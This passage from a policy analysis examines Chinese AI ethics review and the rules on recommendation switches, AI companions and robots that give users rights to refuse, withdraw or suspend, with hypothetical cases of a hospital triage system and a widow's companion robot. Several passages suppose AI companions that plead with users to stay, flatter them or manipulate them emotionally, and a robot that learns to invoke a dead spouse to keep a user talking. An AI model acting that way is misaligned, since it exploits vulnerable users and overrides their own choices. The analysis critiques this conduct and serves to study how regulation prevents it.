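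Article 15(3) also differs in who holds the power. It refers to users (使用者), while the control clause refers to humans in general. For a delivery algorithm or a system that screens job applicants, "users" could easily mean the company's staff and exclude the people whose work or applications the system evaluates.

Article 15(3) covers people's ability to control an AI system, which the Norms mostly left to gradual progress. Developers can support claims about robustness and monitoring with test results, and the ethics committee raises these matters while the design can still change. But the article sets no minimum standard for robustness or for how quickly a user must be able to intervene, so two committees could reach opposite decisions about the same system.

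### A hospital triage system

Suppose a provincial hospital is developing emergency department software that ranks patients by urgency and sends them to a doctor or the waiting room without a nurse's approval. The software belongs to the third group on the high-risk list because it is highly autonomous and its mistakes could endanger patients' health.

The project leader would explain to the hospital's ethics committee how the algorithm works, where the old patient records used to train it came from, and how it would be tested. The risk assessment might cover the possibility that the software mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. The emergency plan might be for nurses to resume triage if the system fails.

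Under Article 15(3), the committee could ask how the software performs when a blood-pressure monitor breaks, or when a bus crash brings in 40 patients at once. It could also ask whether a nurse can see the reasons for a ranking and move a patient up the queue. A sensible committee would send the project back if overruling the software meant going through six screens and entering a supervisor's password.

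If the committee approves the revised version, the hospital must still apply for expert re-examination by the provincial authorities, or by the central ministry if the hospital is directly under one. Under the 2023 measures, the panel includes at least five respected specialists from related fields, and experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the hospital's committee can't take part. The panel checks whether the original review followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, and two-thirds of all its members must agree on the result. The authorities have 30 days to reply.

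The hospital's committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. If the committee approves the project, the hospital has 30 days to register it on a national platform. The committee then checks the project at least every six months, for example to see whether the software has started to underrate elderly patients. If the hospital later wanted the software to prescribe drugs as well, the risks would probably change enough to require a new review and another expert re-examination.

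The nurse gains a lot from this process, but the patient is in a weaker position. During a trial, the 2023 measures require informed consent from patients who count as research participants, so those patients could decline to take part. Once the software is in routine use, ethics review does not guarantee patients a human alternative. The Norms recognise a right to refuse, but a patient cannot enforce it. A second hospital that bought the finished software might not need an ethics review, because the high-risk list covers research and development. The Norms would still apply to that hospital, since they also cover buyers.

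The result also depends on who sits on the committee. In Zhang (2026), *AI与伦理*, the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says that the ability of review committees varies widely, and that those without the relevant expertise should at least bring in independent advisers. 每经网's *伦理审查智能体系统“一鉴”2.0发布* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that supports ethics reviews and, since July 2026, covers AI projects, mainly in medicine. This could help a small hospital, provided that its committee doesn't approve an autonomous triage system solely on the software's recommendation.

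### What the review measures owe to the Norms

The purpose clause in the Norms, as China's Ministry of Science and Technology published it, includes the phrase "promote fairness, justice, harmony and security" (促进公平、公正、和谐、安全). Article 1 of the 2026 Review Measures repeats these words in the same order and adds "responsible innovation".

Article 3 of the 2026 text lists seven principles, five of which already appear in the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 measures. The two additions are protecting privacy and security (保护隐私安全) and ensuring controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信), which exactly match two of the Norms' six basic requirements. An earlier draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, also listed controllability and trustworthiness, but instead of privacy it had "strengthening accountability", another of the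 Norms' six requirements.

The drafters therefore probably consulted the Norms or something based on them. But "controllable" and "trustworthy" are common words in Chinese AI policy, and Article 1 does not include the Norms among its legal bases, which are the law on scientific progress, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 measures. The draft and the industry ministry's account of the background also omit the Norms. The plan for review committees predates the Norms, so the Norms did not create ethics review. More probably, they helped make controllability a separate subject within it.

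The clearest legal link between the Norms and ethics review is in local guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, which Chongqing, a province-level municipality in south-western China, issued in December 2024. Article 1 lists the Norms as one basis for the guidelines. Article 2 adds the Norms' four activities to the work that needs ethics review, including the purchase and consumption of AI products, so a literal reading would require a research institute in Chongqing to get a review before buying a chatbot subscription.

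Nobody is likely to apply the guidelines that way, and Article 27 says they offer only general guidance. They took effect on 1 February 2025. Like the national measures, they leave penalties to other laws. Chongqing thus gave the Norms a review procedure without making them binding.

### Evidence from practice

Little evidence is available on how organisations have responded. Between May and July 2024, about half a year after the 2023 measures took effect, Xia, Wang and Ge surveyed 313 organisations in fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI. All 53 medical institutions had an ethics committee, as did 87% of the universities, but only 17 of the 89 companies did. Thirteen of those 17 committees had fewer than the legal minimum of seven members.

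This left only four companies with a committee of the required size. The others were not necessarily breaking the rules, since a company needs its own committee only if its research is ethically sensitive. The sample came from organisations that had taken part in national biomedical research projects, so it is weak evidence about large AI companies. But these organisations had more reason than most to be familiar with ethics review, so the result raises doubts about a system that relies on companies to review their own research.

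The government seems to have recognised that the review system needed help. In May 2026, the industry ministry announced a pilot programme in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the reasons. The programme was to run from 1 June to 30 November in one or two cities per province, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The cities were to help establish committees and service centres, test the review procedure and turn what they learned into technical standards. Those standards could eventually make the controllability test less vague.

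The pilot also required provincial authorities to carry out at least three expert re-examinations, which is few for a country with so many AI developers but may be enough to find faults in the procedure. On 26 August the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities, according to the Beijing News report *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026), which gives no count of projects.

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public figures on how many AI projects committees had reviewed or refused, or on penalties under the 2026 Review Measures. The cities' final reports may include some of these figures. Chongqing's annual form for review committees, for example, has lines for the number of reviews, appeals and expert re-examinations, but not for refusals.

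## How rights to leave and to stop entered rules for apps, companions and robots

Documents on particular kinds of product have gone further than ethics review in letting people refuse or leave. Four of them, published between the end of 2021 and November 2026, require or recommend that companies build one or more of the three rights into their products.

| Document | Issuer | Binding? | Which of the three rights |
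|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions, in force March 2022 | Cyberspace Administration | Yes | Refuse, for personalised recommendations only |
| Measures on human-like AI interaction services, in force July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and four other departments | Yes | Withdraw |
| Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0, May 2026 | Cybersecurity standards committee TC260 | No | Refuse or withdraw, as a general right to opt out |
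| Ethics guidelines for intelligent robot research and development, November 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | No | Withdraw and suspend |

### A switch for personalised recommendations

The Cyberspace Administration published its provisions on recommendation algorithms three months after the Norms, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter search results or dispatch work, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

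Providers must include an option in the product's interface to turn off personalised recommendation, and must explain the basic logic of the recommendations. This right to refuse is narrow but practical, because people can decline personalisation and keep using the app, which the Norms did not guarantee. If a shopper turns personalisation off, an algorithm will presumably still decide which products appear first.

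The switch does not help couriers, because their apps assign orders rather than recommend them. It also protects only people who find and use it. Another rule in the provisions bars companies from using a customer's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonably different prices, and it applies even if the customer has never used the switch.

### Leaving an AI companion

The main difficulty with companion apps is that they make users want to stay, which weakens any right that depends on the user's initiative. The Cyberspace Administration began to regulate these apps in December 2025. Its draft measures covered any product that simulates a human personality and interacts with people emotionally, and were open for comment until 25 January 2026. It issued the final version on 10 April with the state planning commission, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator, and the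 measures took effect on 15 July.

The final measures are narrower than the draft. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation (2026), they apply only to sustained emotional interaction and exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve it. Article 1 bases the measures on laws about cybersecurity, data, personal information and the protection of minors online, and does not mention the Norms.

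Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exercise the right to withdraw. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must promptly stop the service and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. An ordinary app can make leaving difficult by hiding the exit in a menu, but a companion can also respond with pleas to stay.

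Article 18 requires reminders even for users who do not ask to leave. Providers must make clear to all users that they are talking to an AI service. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must use a pop-up or something equally noticeable to repeat that AI generates the content. After every two hours of continuous use, the service must also remind the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents the two-hour reminder as a measure for dependent users, but Article 18 applies it to all users. The draft was slightly firmer, since it would have required providers to prompt users to take a break, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

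Other articles restrict the design itself. Article 8 forbids providers to flatter users excessively and induce dependence in ways that damage their real relationships, or to manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Article 10 forbids services that aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them addicted. Like the pricing rule, which covers shoppers even if they never find the off switch, these bans protect users who never try to leave.

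Providers must also set up an ethics review system and keep an emergency contact for each user. They must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and send the results to the provincial internet regulator. App stores must check that providers of companion apps have done this.

The measures do not give users the right to suspend a system. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must limit or suspend the service, and the authorities can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) if the violation harmed someone's life or health. These fines are very small for a large technology company, so the power to close the service is the stronger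 deterrent.

It is harder to tell when a company has broken the rules on dependence. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, questions how the bans on flattery and induced dependence can work in practice, and notes that general chatbots can create dependence too. If someone gradually comes to confide in a work assistant every night, the assistant might fall within the measures, because the exclusion covers only services without sustained emotional interaction, but its provider could be slow to notice the change. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, consider the test for vulnerable users too simple and want it to include mental condition. The measures reserve their special protections for minors and the elderly, so a severely depressed 35-year-old gets only the general ones, including the duty to intervene in a crisis.

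The first effects were partly unintended. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove user-created companions from their Doubao and Qwen apps on 15 July (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*). Both companies cited uncertainty about the new rules, and many users were unhappy. The People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) found that apps such as EVE and MoMood now required users' real names and emergency contacts, and that some platforms locked out minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. These changes show that companies reacted to the measures, but not how easily a user who is attached to a companion can leave.

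### Human leadership in the TC260 guidelines

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, took a broader approach in its Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0, published on 19 May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, names Tsinghua University, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafters, so some of the companies that the guidelines address helped to write them. The April draft listed the weakening of human control as one of five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026).

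The guidelines call for ensuring that "the leadership over AI applications belongs to humans". Developers and providers should set up mechanisms for human control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, and keep human judgment, supervision and correction in key processes. This is more workable than a duty of control at all times, but someone must decide which stages are key. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation of TC260's summary, lists five key scenarios: life and health, social governance, information and news, knowledge production, and finance.

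According to the same summary, service providers should guarantee a right to opt out and establish emergency intervention. Opting out could mean declining a service at the start or leaving it later, so it may cover two of the three rights, but the summary describes no procedure for either. Emergency intervention resembles the right to suspend, but the provider is responsible for it. The guidelines also give users the sound advice to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and avoid becoming dependent on it, though this offers little help to people who are already dependent.

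The guidelines are a reference document. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that they combine existing law with common industry practice and create no new rules. One of their principles, "controllability and trustworthiness", shares its name with the heading of the Norms' control clause, but that alone does not show that the drafters took it from the Norms.

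### Stopping a robot

The most detailed provisions on stopping a system concern robots. On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, written by the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Gu (2026) reported in the People's Daily article *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* that the guidelines are for research institutions and researchers to consult. The subcommittee had earlier written guidelines in the same format on brain–computer interfaces, which the ministry published in February 2024.

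According to the Xinhua report *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (Wen, 2026), robots should always remain under effective human supervision, authorisation and "suspendable control" (可中止控制). The control clause uses the same verb, 中止, for suspending a system. Developers should build a mechanism for handing control to a human, who can then pause, adjust or terminate the robot's operation when necessary. Termination is thus a separate option for robots, whereas the control clause mentions only suspension.

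"When necessary" is weaker than the control clause's "at any time", and the published accounts do not specify who decides what is necessary. But it leaves room to keep a robot running while it is helping someone down the stairs. In a related point, Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, told Liu Yin (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, that engineers can sometimes reverse a software error, but a robot's misjudgement may lead to a physical action that nobody can undo.

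Li Tao, a researcher at Nankai University, told the same newspaper that supervision must be a practical ability to understand, judge and intervene. This is close to the idea of meaningful human control, and it explains why the guidelines also cover robots that keep learning, since a person who understands a robot when it leaves the factory may no longer understand it a year later. Developers should consider how learning affects supervision and keep the robot's behaviour within what people can supervise and correct. They should define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a human must confirm its actions. A major update, a new function, greater autonomy or a new setting calls for a new risk assessment and, if necessary, another ethics review.

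Developers of robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess the risks of attachment, dependence and difficulty in leaving. They should provide ways to exit an interaction and to end the relationship, and must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment.

Some of the wording, including the protection of people's autonomy in making decisions, resembles the control clause. But Gu, Wen and Liu Yin do not name the Norms as a source in their accounts. Gu mentions only a general duty to follow laws, ethics norms for science and technology, and professional consensus.

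### A widow and her companion robot

Suppose an 82-year-old widow lives alone with a companion robot her son bought. It chats with her, reminds her to take her tablets and follows her around the flat. After a year, she spends most of the day talking to it and has stopped going to her weekly card game.

She is free to switch the robot off, but she doesn't want to. She would lose the tablet reminders and the company, and she might feel that she was abandoning a friend. Leaving would be even harder if the manufacturer had designed the robot to tell her how much it misses her. A right to withdraw helps people who want to leave and can't, but it does much less for someone who wants to stay partly because of the product's design.

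Several sets of rules could apply to such a robot. In the commentary *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Han Kun lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an elder-care robot with a lifelike face, which combines emotional interaction, a human appearance and physical behaviour. They conclude that no single set of specialised rules fully covers its ethical risks. The measures on human-like interaction probably apply to the widow's robot because it offers the public sustained emotional support.

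Under those measures, the robot must stop talking when she tells it to, without pleading. It must remind her of the time after two hours of continuous use and, if she seems too dependent, remind her that AI generates its words. The provider must guide her towards healthy use, display the risks clearly and respond to her requests for help. If she says she intends to kill herself, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact, who may be her son.

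The reminders are probably the least effective part, because she already knows she is talking to a robot. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told the People's Daily Overseas Edition that children who use these services may gradually come to care less about whether they are talking to a machine than about getting a response. The same could easily be true of a lonely adult. Yao also argued that showing pop-ups does not prove a platform has done its duty, because it matters whether the design encourages continued interaction and dependence.

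The final measures would protect the widow less than the draft in one respect. Mayer Brown notes that the draft prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. Article 15 of the final text has no such ban, and Article 14 bans virtual relatives only for minors. The robot could therefore imitate her late husband, although separate draft rules on digital humans published in April 2026 would regulate the use of a dead person's identity.

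The robot guidelines could help her earlier, during design, when the developer should consider how attached a lonely user might become and how she could leave. Ending the relationship is different from ending a conversation for the night. The published accounts do not describe how the relationship should end, but a sensible process might reduce the conversations over several weeks, move the tablet reminders to her phone and involve her son or a community worker.

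The ban on optimising for attachment could make a larger difference. If engineers reward the robot for longer conversations, it may learn to mention her husband whenever she is about to stop, without being programmed to. Under the guidelines, engineers should not use that reward, and should be able to notice and correct the habit if it develops anyway. The ban is also easier to check than Article 10 of the binding measures. A company can deny that it aims to make people addicted, but an inspector who sees its training objective can tell whether it rewards longer use.

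None of this settles whether she ought to leave. The control clause protects people's power to make their own decisions, and she may reasonably prefer the robot to the card game. If her son gets rid of the robot against her wishes, a human is in control, but it isn't the person who lives with the robot. The manufacturer could also end the service for commercial reasons, because the right to leave a companion does not include a right to keep it, as users of Doubao and Qwen discovered. Article 20 of the measures would then require advance notice or, where that is impossible, a prompt announcement.

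### Whether reference documents matter

However, two of the four documents are only for reference, including the one with the fullest provisions on stopping a system. The robot guidelines give no authority the power to fine a manufacturer that trains its robot to maximise attachment. Article 10 of the binding measures might apply, but the authorities would have to prove that inducing dependence was an aim of the service.

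Defenders of such documents can reply that guidance influences ethics reviews and technical standards, which have more practical force. The influence on ethics reviews is plausible. Providers of companion services must have a review system, and Duan and colleagues think companion robots may need expert re-examination because they affect users' emotions. A committee judging a robot's controllability needs concrete questions, and the robot guidelines include several. Gong also called on ethics committees to improve their assessment and follow-up of embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body).

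The evidence that TC260's May guidelines have influenced standards consists mostly of stated intentions. The guidelines are meant to serve regulators and testing institutions as well as companies. In Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which helped to draft the guidelines, called for standards to support the measures on human-like interaction, but he did not say that the guidelines would be their basis. TC260's later work also shows little influence from them. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), published in September, includes a principle on preventing loss of control, but its preface presents the document as building on the framework's two earlier versions.

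Chongqing's review guidelines cite the Norms as a basis, which shows that a non-binding text can become part of a review procedure. As of early December 2026, no published review decision or technical standard appeared to rely on the TC260 or robot guidelines, though the robot guidelines were less than a week old.

The exemption from expert re-examination for systems already covered by another filing regime could also weaken the route through ethics review. Duan and colleagues suggest that a companion product may qualify once it has completed the safety assessment and algorithm filing under the human-like interaction measures, if that filing includes ethical requirements. The outside experts best placed to apply the robot guidelines might then never review the widow's robot.
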